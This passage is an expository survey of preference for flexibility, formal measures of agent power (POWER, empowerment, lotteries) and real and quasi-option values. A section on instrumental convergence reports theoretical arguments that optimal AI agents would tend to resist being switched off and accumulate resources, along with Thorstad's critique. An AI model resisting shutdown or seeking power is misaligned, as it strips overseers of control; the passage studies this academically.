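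*Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* (Gorno and Natenzon, 2018) shows that any ranking with a preference for flexibility fits a pessimist of this kind. With finitely many options, a short construction shows why. Give each menu F a score u(F) that matches the ranking, and create one taste for each menu. Under the taste for F, every item in F is worth u(F), and every other item is worth the best menu's score. Menu A then gets u(F) if F contains all of A, and the best menu's score otherwise. A's worst result is therefore the lowest score of any menu that contains all of A. This is u(A), because adding options never lowers a menu's score.

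So a diner who satisfies all of Kreps's axioms could also be a pessimist with a different list of tastes, and a pessimist who violates submodularity could be adding up tastes, some of which they would rather leave unsatisfied. Gorno (2011), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, proves that every ranking of menus from a finite list fits a sum if tastes can count against a menu. For example, the five yes-or-no tastes produce the pessimistic diner's values with weights of 2 for steak only and salad only, 1 for steak or soup and salad or soup, and −2 for steak or salad. Kreps's axioms make it possible for all the weights to be positive.

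### Using lotteries to identify the tastes

The dinner example already has two lists of tastes that fit the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example with two people who both rank menus by size. In terms of dinner, suppose Ana and Ben each have three possible moods, with these scores:

| Dish | Ana's moods 1, 2, 3 | Ben's moods 1, 2, 3 |
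|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Salad | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Soup | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

In each mood, Ana has one favourite and doesn't care which of the other two dishes she gets. Ben always has a first, second and third choice. A menu with one, two or three dishes is worth 4, 5 or 6 to Ana and 3, 5 or 6 to Ben. Both rank menus by the number of dishes, so they make the same choices among menus, although they have no mood in common.

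Dekel and colleagues call the set of a person's possible future tastes the *subjective state space* because an observer infers it from the person's choices instead of specifying it in advance. They wanted to describe people who know that something unforeseen may happen but can't list the possibilities. If many different lists of tastes fit the same choices, an observer can't use a list's length to measure how uncertain someone is.

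They solve this by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose one menu offers steak or a coin toss between salad and soup, and a longer menu adds a coin toss between steak and salad. Assume that in any given mood, a person values a lottery at its average score. Ana values both menus at 5, because the new coin toss is never better for her than the best option on the short menu. Ben values the short menu at 4.5 and the longer one at 5, because in his second mood steak and the first coin toss are each worth 1, while the new coin toss is worth 1.5. So Ben would pay a little for the longer menu and Ana wouldn't.

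To see why this works in general, we can draw all the lotteries over three dishes as points in a triangle, with a sure dish at each corner. If the person values a lottery at the average of its dishes' values, weighted by their probabilities, each taste corresponds to a direction in the triangle, and the person picks the point on the menu that lies farthest in that direction. If we cut a thin sliver off one side of a disc-shaped menu, only tastes that point towards that side lose anything, so a person who minds the cut must have a taste pointing roughly that way. Repeating this around the disc reveals every taste.

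Dekel and colleagues prove that the list of a person's possible tastes, called the subjective state space, is essentially unique if the person values lotteries by their average utility in every mood. Besides some basic conditions, they need only assume that the person doesn't care whether randomising among the items on a menu is allowed. A stronger assumption about mixing menus makes the value of a menu a sum over tastes. They also show that a person who is more uncertain, in a sense they define through choices, must have a larger subjective state space. They admit that menus of lotteries are artificial for food, but point out that a diner who orders an unfamiliar dish is in effect choosing a lottery over flavours.

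Nehring (1999) identifies the tastes differently, using a model in which the menu a person will get can depend on an uncertain event and every taste is a yes-or-no taste. Dekel and colleagues report that his list of tastes is unique under that restriction but usually longer than necessary. In the dinner example, ranking the menus as the two ordinary tastes do requires at least four yes-or-no tastes. Four are enough if one drops the "steak or salad" taste and gives the "steak only" and "salad only" tastes a weight of 2 each.

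### How likely a taste is and how strong it is

Even with lotteries, choices among menus don't reveal how likely each taste is. Suppose the diner thinks the two moods equally likely, and getting the right dish instead of the wrong one is worth 3 in either mood. Each mood then contributes an expected gain of 1.5. The contributions would be the same if the steak mood had a probability of 0.75 and a gain of 2, and the salad mood had a probability of 0.25 and a gain of 6. The diner would make the same choices among menus in both cases, because those choices depend only on each mood's probability multiplied by its gain.

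Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates the two by letting the menu depend on something everyone can observe. In his example, a retailer signs a supply contract before knowing demand, and the order options depend on consumer confidence. The diner's menu could depend on the weather. Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and each day's menu has two lottery tickets, one more likely to bring salad and the other more likely to bring steak. The diner will use the salad ticket only in a salad mood. If they are indifferent between raising the chance of salad by one percentage point on the hot day's salad ticket and by three points on the cold day's, then a salad mood must be three times as likely on a hot day.

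Suppose a similar comparison shows that a steak mood is half as likely on a hot day as on a cold one. If p is the chance of a salad mood on a cold day, then the chances of a salad mood and a steak mood on a hot day are 3p and ½(1 − p). These add up to 1, so p = 0.2, and the chance of a salad mood on a hot day is 0.6.

This calculation assumes that the weather changes how likely each mood is but not how strong it is. Sadowski shows that this assumption places no restriction on the choices people can make among such contracts, so we can't use those choices to test it. His method also needs the observable conditions to shift the probabilities in enough different ways, so it wouldn't work if the diner's moods had nothing to do with the weather.

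### Does the diner ever order the salad?

What the diner orders on the night is further evidence about their tastes. In Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, an observer sees both the person's ranking of menus and how often they pick each item from a menu. Two conditions link these observations:

- If adding an item makes a menu strictly better, the person must sometimes choose that item from the longer menu.
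- If the person sometimes chooses an item for reasons other than breaking a tie, adding it must make the menu strictly better.

A diner offered two identical plates of steak may choose either one, but removing one would leave the diner no worse off. To handle such ties, Ahn and Sarver ask whether a person would still sometimes choose an item after small changes to it and to the rest of the menu. If one of the identical plates were made slightly worse, the diner would never choose it.

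If a person's ranking of menus and later choices from them each fit a model with a finite list of tastes, these two conditions hold exactly when the same tastes and probabilities explain both the ranking and the choices. In that case, the probabilities are unique. A diner who orders steak from {steak, salad} three times in four is in a steak mood with probability 0.75, so the gains in the example above must be 2 and 6.

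A diner who pays extra for a menu with salad but never orders it breaks Ahn and Sarver's first condition, which lets an option add value only if the person sometimes uses it. They may have misjudged their future tastes, or they may like having salad available even if they don't eat it, a motive the condition excludes. A diner who orders salad but would not have paid to have it on the menu breaks the second condition, which suggests they didn't foresee wanting it. After only a few dinners, it would be hard to tell a diner who never orders salad from one who seldom does.

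Dean and McNeill (2014), in an experimental paper also called *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested these conditions with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers added pairs of three-digit numbers for up to 15 minutes. A "Low" contract paid a small amount for reaching a low target, a "High" contract paid more for a high target, and a "Flex" contract offered both. One Flex contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums and $0.40 in total for 50. The workers chose between contracts before starting and could find out later how much effort they felt like making.

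Among workers who avoided plainly worse choices, 35% would pay to have Flex rather than either of the other two in the basic version, and 48% would do so for at least some of the payments and targets. Only 6% ever strictly preferred a smaller set of options. Nearly half of all participants failed the test for avoiding plainly worse choices, and including them raised the 35% figure to 43%.

The workers' later behaviour mostly matched what they had paid for. Those who paid for Flex over Low were more likely to use the high target, and those who paid for Flex over High were more likely to use the low one. Among workers who were not indifferent, 96% of those who used the low target had strictly preferred Flex to High, and 83% of those who used the high target had strictly preferred Flex to Low. However, Ahn and Sarver's conditions concern one person's choices, while Dean and McNeill estimated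 how often whole groups of workers chose each target.

A further experiment made the number of sums needed for the high target random. Workers learned the number after choosing a contract but before starting work, and more of them wanted Flex than when the number was fixed. If they had wanted Flex only because they liked having a choice, the added uncertainty should have made no difference. The experiment changed only how uncertain workers were, so it doesn't rule out that some also liked having a choice.

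## Does having more options mean achieving more goals?

Kreps explained a preference for longer menus by supposing that diners don't yet know what they will want. The same idea lets us measure the power of an agent whose goal is unknown, by averaging how well it could do from its present state across many goals it might have. Turner and colleagues call this *average optimal value*.

In this model, a goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. V*_R(s) is the most reward the agent can expect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. Average optimal value is the mean of V*_R(s) over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions.

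This total has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues correct both and call the result POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

POWER is a weighted average of the reward at each step, starting from the next step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

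### How the average grows with the number of options

Suppose an agent can enter any of n rooms in one step and stay there, and each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent will go to the best room. The highest of n such numbers is below x only if all of them are, which has probability xⁿ, so its expected value is

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

POWER is 1/2 for one room, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Going from one room to two adds 0.167, and going from nine to ten adds 0.009. Each added room also raises empowerment by less than the one before, but empowerment has no upper limit, whereas POWER can never exceed 1.

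In general, the number of reachable states only sets an upper limit on POWER. If the agent can reach k states in one or more steps, it can't earn more per step than the best of them gives, so with these random rewards POWER is at most k/(k + 1). It is at least 1/2, because an agent that ignored its goal would earn that on average.

The position between those limits depends on what the agent can do after it arrives. Turner and colleagues describe two states, one where the agent can stay and one it must leave at once. The two states could be a study and a balcony where nobody can stand for more than one step. From the study, the agent can be in either place after any number of steps, so it has one bit of empowerment at every horizon. Its POWER there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. If the agent could also stay on the balcony, its POWER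 would be 2/3 for every γ.

POWER also depends on the choices an agent has along the way. Suppose that one building has two corridors that lead to different rooms, and another has two corridors that each lead to both rooms. An agent about to choose a corridor has one bit of empowerment at every horizon in both buildings, but it can choose the corridor and the room separately only in the second. With γ = 0.5, its POWER is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to criticize empowerment, though they accept that measuring control over whole paths instead of single later states could fix the problem.

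Average optimal value has the same form as Kreps's formula, with reward functions in place of tastes and the ways the agent can spread its visits over states in place of dishes. Adding an option therefore never lowers it. Like Kreps's formula, it can't separate how likely a goal is from how large its rewards are.

### When one future contains a copy of another

POWER depends on the chosen distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to sit in a locked cell, the agent in the cell has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that holds whatever distribution one starts from.

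A visit pattern is the visit distribution of one policy. The patterns available from state s contain a *copy* of those available from state s′ if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every pattern from s′ into one from s. If s has such a copy, *most* distributions of goals give s at least as much POWER as s′. "Most" means that if the rewards in any bounded-reward distribution are reassigned to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions give s more POWER than s′ as give s′ more than s. This holds for every discount factor.

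Suppose hall L leads only to room X, and hall R leads to rooms Y and Z. The agent stays in whichever room it enters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to the three rooms. The agent has more POWER in L in the two cases where X gets the 3, and more in R in the other four. The proof matches each assignment that favours L with a different one that favours R, by swapping the rewards of X and Y. At least as many assignments therefore favour R as favour L.

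Turner and colleagues also prove a result about actions. If the future after one action contains a copy of the future after another, and the agent can enter the two regions only through these actions, then the first action is optimal for at least as many reassignments of the rewards as the second. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the copy needs to include only the states or cycles where the agent could end up. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular final state if it could settle in at least two others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other final situations open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's score.

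The theorem requires an exact copy, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the door to Y leads to Z one time in a hundred, and the door to Z leads to Y equally often. The agent in R can no longer be certain of reaching any one room, so its future no longer contains a copy of the sure route from L to X. It has almost as much power as before, but the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries in their general results hard to satisfy, and they expect irregular randomness to cause trouble for the long-run result too. They also assume a finite number of states, an agent that observes its state fully, and optimal behaviour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results from optimal behaviour to many other ways of making decisions.

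### When the more powerful move is a detour

Optimal agents do not always tend to seek POWER. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often.

The same numbers arise in a small building. A hall has doors to rooms X and Y, and one-way doors lead from X to Y and from Y to Z. The agent can stay in any of the three rooms. Rewards are random as before, and γ is close to 1. From X the agent can settle in any of the three rooms, so its POWER is 3/4. From Y it can settle in two, so its POWER is 2/3. But entering X is the best move only if X is the best room, which has probability 1/3. If Y or Z is best, the agent does better to go straight to Y, because going through X means spending an extra step in a worse room.

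An agent that enters Y when X is best can never go back for X, whereas one that enters X unnecessarily loses only one step. POWER favours X because it averages the sizes of these losses, but counting how often each move is best ignores the sizes and favours Y. The result about actions doesn't cover this building, because the agent can reach Y through X.

POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to reach everything it could reach. Turner and colleagues point out that some way of choosing a lottery ticket would pick the winner, but nobody would say that the buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows.

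In one example, an agent has a vast number of actions. From the left-hand state, half the actions lead to one final room and half to another. From the right-hand state, one action leads to a third room, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. With random rewards and γ close to 1, the left-hand state has a POWER of 2/3 and the right-hand state has 3/4. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the third or fourth room, so for that agent the right-hand state is worth only 1/2 and the left-hand state is better.

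The agent can also gain power by learning, without moving. Where it chooses between left and right, its POWER is 0.5 if it acts at random and 0.75 once it knows how to reach the three easy rooms. If it knew how to reach all five, its POWER would be 0.83.

### Does a count of goals predict behaviour?

Turner and colleagues wanted to clarify *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with many different goals will find the same things useful, such as survival and resources. They suggest that an agent optimising its average reward would generally stop people from switching it off if it could, and conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that their theorems don't show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

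He first distinguishes whether power is useful from whether an agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So even if power helps with most goals, an agent may give up some of it for something else it values.

Thorstad then objects that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not taking power from people. A defender could reply that an agent needs as many resources as possible to protect its options. Thorstad answers, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humans might remove options because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. He adds that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The theorems' use of the word "power" doesn't help the defender either,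 since an agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from being in a better position to achieve its goals.

He next objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its future contains a copy of every alternative, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. In the example with two halls, replacing room X with three connected sheep rooms raises how often L is the better choice from one time in three to three in five.

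If we accept this result, designers could make shutdown attractive just by adding sheep. If we reply that a sensible agent would see the sheep rooms as nearly the same, we are no longer counting states equally, so we also can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state. Counting options as a measure of freedom had the same problem with the red car and the blue car. A defender can still plausibly say that the states open to a surviving agent differ in ways that matter for many goals, but that is a judgement about goals and doesn't follow from the number of states.

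Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about an agent with particular rewards from what it would do if those rewards were reassigned. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even though most reassignments of its values would lead it to avoid shutdown. The natural reply is that slightly different training could easily have given it one of those other sets of values. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A different upbringing would not easily have reversed those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more dangerous.

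Turner and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They note that some reassignments may be likelier in practice than others, and that designers try to specify good reward functions, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. So neither side treats the share of reassignments as a probability. They disagree about how unlikely training makes the harmful ones, and the theorems can't settle that because their model doesn't include training. In support of his view, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act.

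### Power as a set of lotteries

The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to agents that collect a reward at every step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general account, in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. A strategy fixes what the agent does at each choice, and so determines a probability distribution over outcomes, which Tarsney calls a *lottery*. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about.

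This definition already accounts for reliability. A lever that always works offers a lottery with all the probability on one outcome, while a button that sometimes misses puts some of the probability on other outcomes. With three outcomes, an agent's power is a region of the triangle used earlier for lotteries over three dishes, where each corner is a sure outcome.

Tarsney then asks which of two regions we should expect an agent to choose if we don't know its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and that its utilities come from some distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules no goals out, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. He requires the answer to hold for every such distribution.

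| How the larger region relates to the smaller one | Choice of an agent with unknown goals |
|---|---|
| Contains all of it and more | More likely to choose the larger |
| Surrounds it, with room to spare on every side | Almost certain to choose the larger |
| Contains a relabelled copy of it and more | At least as likely to choose the larger |
| Surrounds a relabelled copy, with room to spare | More likely to choose the larger |

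Swapping the names of outcomes gives a relabelled copy, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The second row holds because the agent can always improve slightly on its favourite lottery in the smaller region by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the larger region contains the resulting lottery. Such an agent would also accept a small enough risk of something bad to get the larger region.

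The guarantee in the third row is weaker because the extra lotteries may be useless. Suppose one path gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes, and another offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the first path's only lottery into one of the second path's lotteries, and the second path has one more. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will take the first path, and an agent with the opposite preference will take the second path. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to choose the second path.

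Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so these relations often leave two options unranked. Tarsney considers a measure that gives a single number instead. It takes the highest probability the agent can give each *event*, meaning each set of outcomes, and averages these probabilities over all events.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking, including the event average, can work for all agents with unknown goals. His proof uses three outcomes and compares two powers. The first can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Tarsney calls agents "easy to please" if they are happy with all but a few outcomes. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to be satisfied if it rules that outcome out, but has only a 4/5 chance if it boosts a good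 one. A "hard to please" agent that likes only one outcome has a 3/5 chance of getting it by boosting it, but only 1/2 by ruling out another. The event average is 0.69 for ruling out and 0.65 for boosting, so it ranks the two powers in the wrong order for the hard-to-please agent.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer anything else, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about AI agents with a good chance of dominating the world than about agents that live among many others of similar strength. One agent's power, in this sense, does not always reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

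### Two levers against three buttons

The measures can disagree even about a simple choice between two machines. Station A has two levers that always work. The other machine has three buttons, and each produces its own outcome with probability 0.8 and each of the other two buttons' outcomes with probability 0.1. The agent chooses only once and must keep the result.

| Measure | Two levers | Three buttons |
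|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | 2 | 3 |
| Sure outcomes | 2 | 0 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 0.66 |
| Average optimal value, uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Event average | 0.75 | 0.7625 |

The buttons' empowerment, worked out as for station B, is 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66 bits.

With uniform random rewards, the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4 on average, and the other two average 3/8. An agent that presses the button for its favourite gets 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.675 on average. With the levers, it always gets the better of two outcomes, which is worth 2/3 on average, or about 0.667.

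The event average for the buttons is taken over the eight events that their three outcomes can form. The agent can give each of the three single outcomes a probability of 0.8, each of the three pairs 0.9, the full set 1 and the empty set 0. These add up to 6.1, so the average is 6.1/8 = 0.7625. With the levers, the agent can guarantee any event that includes at least one of the levers' two outcomes, which is three quarters of all events.

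The event average is a special case of average optimal value. If a separate fair coin flip decides whether each outcome is worth 1 or 0, the outcomes worth 1 form a random event, and the agent's best expected reward is the highest probability with which it can make that event happen.

The buttons overtake the levers at the same hit rate under both averages because uniform and coin-toss rewards are both spread symmetrically around their mean. When such rewards are independent, the best of three beats the mean by one and a half times as much as the best of two does. Buttons with a hit rate of h deliver a share (3h − 1)/2 of the best-of-three gain, so they overtake the levers when h passes 7/9, or about 0.78. Their empowerment doesn't reach 1 bit until h is about 0.90. Between these two rates, the buttons are better on average for achieving goals, but the levers give more control. Station B's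 four buttons, with a hit rate of 0.4, were too unreliable for the two measures to disagree. Their average optimal value is 0.56, well below that of station A's two levers.

Which machine is better also depends on what kind of goals the agent has, as in Tarsney's proof. Suppose the levers produce two of the three outcomes that the buttons produce. An agent that wants exactly one of the three, with each equally likely to be the one it wants, gets it with probability 0.8 using the buttons and 2/3 using the levers. An agent that wants to avoid exactly one of them succeeds with probability 0.9 using the buttons and 1 using the levers. Tarsney's four relations leave the machines unranked, because the levers can reach corners of the triangle that the buttons can't, while the buttons cover an area and the levers cover only an edge.

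### Empowerment as a radius

*The Geometry of Empowerment*, by Ji and colleagues, explains where this disagreement comes from. It uses a version of empowerment in which the agent follows policies that react to what happens, and it measures the agent's state at a random stopping time. Each policy produces a probability distribution over that state, so the agent's position again corresponds to a region of reachable distributions.

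They measure distances in this region by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For distributions p and q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The divergence is zero if p and q are the same, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that often happen under p. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment is the radius of the reachable region. The radius is the greatest divergence from the centre q to any reachable distribution, and the centre is the q that makes this greatest divergence as small as possible.

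For the levers, the centre gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, and a lever that always works is log₂ 2 = 1 bit away from it. For the buttons, the centre gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, and each button is 0.8 × log₂ 2.4 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.3 = 0.66 bits away, as before. If the agent can reach each of n outcomes with certainty, the radius is log₂ n, so counting reachable states is a special case.

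Expected reward, by contrast, is linear in the probabilities. Raising the chance of a favourite outcome by one percentage point at the expense of another adds the same amount whether the chance was low or high. A button with a hit rate of 0.8 lies 70% of the way from the centre of the triangle to a corner, so the agent gets 70% of the benefit of a sure choice among three outcomes. But it has only 42% of the empowerment, 0.66 bits out of 1.58, because even occasional misses reduce empowerment sharply.

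Ji and colleagues see the theorem as a precise version of the old idea that highly empowered states are central. In one test, a grid contained a key that opened extra areas, and an agent seeking high empowerment fetched the key before going to the middle of the room. In another grid, divided by a wall with an opening in one corner, an agent with γ = 0.5 had the most empowerment in the middle of each half, while an agent with γ = 0.95 had the most at the opening.

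They also prove that, in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment guarantees some ability to achieve goals. Suppose the agent has a set of ready-made policies, which they call skills, and then learns its reward function and picks the best skill for it. Rewards are independent normal random numbers with a mean of zero and, in the simplest case, a variance equal to the number of states. The average reward of the best skill, J, then satisfies

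J ≥ I/(c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I is the information, in natural-log units, that the choice of skill carries about the later state. The bound is about 0.34 for each bit.

But a position with a higher lower bound can have a lower true value. If only the three outcomes count as states, the bound is 0.34 for the levers and 0.23 for the buttons, while the true values of J are about 0.98 and 1.03. Ji and colleagues give a similar example, comparing two easily separated skills with three that sometimes miss. The bound also loosens as the agent gains targets it can reach with certainty, from 43% of the true value with two such targets to 26% with eight.

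The choice of variance deals with part of the problem that Dreamland raised. If every state is split into two halves and the agent's visits divide evenly between them, doubling the variance of each reward leaves the distribution of returns unchanged. Merely describing the world in finer detail therefore doesn't change the agent's score. But if the agent can choose between the halves, they count as separate options, like the colours of the lamp.

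This guarantee does not hold in continuous worlds. Suppose a robot can stop at any of a thousand points within one millimetre, and its sensor can tell them apart. The robot then has almost 10 bits of empowerment, but if the reward varies smoothly with position, by at most one unit per metre, its choice of point changes the reward by at most a thousandth of a unit. A robot that can only choose between two rooms ten metres apart has one bit, but its choice can change the reward by ten thousand times as much. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit for smooth goals is arbitrarily small.

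The guarantee also fails if some states matter far more than others. An agent may control only things that have no bearing on its goals. Ji and colleagues show that such an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt to its goals. The agent would score low on average optimal value, but only if whoever does the calculation already knows which states matter.

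## What is an option worth when a decision cannot be undone?

Average optimal value rates a position by averaging over the goals an agent might have. Economists who study irreversible decisions usually assume a single goal, the greatest total benefit, and treat the benefit of each choice as uncertain. They then ask how much keeping a choice open is worth until the decision maker knows more.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the basic problem in 1974, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper that year. A planner can develop a valley now or preserve it. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the valley can decide again in a second period, after learning what the preserved valley is worth.

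### The valley and the average

Suppose that developing the valley brings a benefit of 30 in the first period and 60 in the second. Preserving it brings 20 in the first period. In the second, the preserved valley is equally likely to be worth 100, perhaps because a plant there yields a medicine, or 10, so its average value is 55. A planner who replaces the uncertain value with this average has three plans to compare.

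| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Preserve now, develop later | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Preserve for good | 20 | 55 | 75 |

Preserving the valley for now is better than developing it immediately, because the planner can decide later whether to keep it. If the valley turns out to be worth 100, the planner can keep it, and if it turns out to be worth 10, the planner can develop it for 60. The second period then brings 80 on average, for a total of 100.

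Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general reason. Let P and D be the second-period benefits of preservation and development. Then

E[max(P, D)] ≥ max(E[P], E[D])

Choosing the better option after learning P and D is never worse, on average, than choosing one in advance. In the valley, choosing after learning is worth 80 and choosing in advance is worth 60. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts had used the value of choosing in advance.

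The resulting error always favours development. Using the average can only lower the total for preserving, and it doesn't change the total for developing now, because development leaves nothing to decide later. The error can arise even if the planner isn't risk-averse, since the calculation treats an even chance of 100 or 10 as worth exactly 55. Fisher distinguishes this effect from an older idea in environmental economics, also called option value, which depends on risk aversion and can be negative.

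The gain from learning, 100 − 80 = 20, is the *quasi-option value* of preserving the valley. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a tax on developing now that would lead a planner who works with averages to the right decision. Subtracting 20 from the 90 for developing now leaves 70, less than the 80 for preserving now and developing later.

Learning has value only if it could change the decision. If the preserved valley could be worth either 58 or 52, the average would still be 55, but the planner would develop it in the second period either way, so the quasi-option value would be zero. An irreversible act can also be right even when learning has value. If development brought 45 in the first period instead of 30, developing now would be worth 105 and waiting 100. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied that irreversible acts can be right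 in such cases.

### A factory that can wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs 1,600 to build, which the investor cannot recover, and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so 110 next year is worth 100 today, and 200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today.

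The average future price is 200, so building now is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600

An investor who could build only now or never would therefore build. But suppose the investor can wait a year. At a price of 300, the factory will then be worth 300 + 3,000 = 3,300, for a profit of 1,700. At a price of 100, it will be worth only 1,100, so the investor won't build. The value today of waiting is

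½ × 1,700/1.1 = 773

The *real option value* is the gain from being able to wait, 773 − 600 = 173.

A third plan helps explain the 173. An investor could decide now to build next year whatever the price. The factory will be worth 2,200 on average, so this plan is worth (2,200 − 1,600)/1.1 = 545 today. Because this plan delays the factory without using the new information, comparing it with the other two separates the effect of delay from the effect of learning.

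- Delay costs 600 − 545 = 55. The investor loses this year's sale of 200 but saves 145 by paying the 1,600 a year later.
- Learning is worth 773 − 545 = 227. With probability one half, it saves the investor from building a factory that would lose 500 next year, and ½ × 500/1.1 = 227.

So the real option value is 227 − 55, or 173 before rounding, and the quasi-option value is 227.

### Are the two option values the same?

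Fisher argued in a 1997 paper, and again in a 2000 article, that the environmental and financial option values were formally equivalent. If so, environmental economists could borrow results from the much larger literature on investment. He wrote both problems in the same symbols and took the difference between the best an investor can do with and without learning. The first-period benefits cancelled, leaving the quasi-option value, E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

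They cancel only if waiting is the better choice both with and without learning. In the valley, waiting gives the best total with learning, 100, but developing now gives the best total without learning, 90. The difference is 10, while the quasi-option value is 20. In the factory, the difference is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227.

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected Fisher's proof. They split the real option value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which is the effect of delay without learning. The postponement value is −55 for the factory and −10 for the valley. Fisher later conceded that the two option values are equal only in special cases.

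Their split assumes that waiting is best with learning and that acting now beats never acting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, a working paper that he published in 2014 as *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, removed these restrictions. He defined a *simple option value*, the gain from being able to build later without learning anything, compared with never building. His general relation is

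real option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − max(N, 0) + max(B − W, 0)

Here N is the gain from building now over never building, B is the value of building now, and W is the value of waiting with learning. For the factory, the simple option value is 545, so the relation gives a real option value of 227 + 545 − 600, which is 173 with unrounded figures. The relation's last term matters only when building now beats waiting. It keeps the real option value from falling below zero, as it should, because nobody has to use an option to wait.

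The table changes the price of this year's widget and leaves the cost and the later prices as they were.

| Price this year | Build now | Wait and learn | Real option value | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 773 | 373 | 227 |
| 200 | 600 | 773 | 173 | 227 |
| 400 | 800 | 773 | 0 | 227 |

The real option value falls by one for each extra unit of income this year until it reaches zero, at which point the investor should build. The quasi-option value stays the same because it is defined for an investor who is waiting anyway. The two values are equal if the factory costs 2,200 or more. At exactly 2,200, building now and committing to build next year both have a net value of zero, so the whole value of waiting, 500, comes from learning.

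*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) restates both values in terms of financial options. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The chance to build the factory is like a call option with a price of 1,600. It is worth 773. Building at once would bring 600 of that, and traders call the other 173 the option's time value. The quasi-option value is the value of the call option or of the matching put option, the right to sell at the same fixed price, whichever is smaller. For the factory, the put is worth 227, so that is the quasi-option value. The paper concludes that the quasi-option value is of little practical use, partly because comparing 227 with 600 seems to favor building now, even though waiting is worth more.

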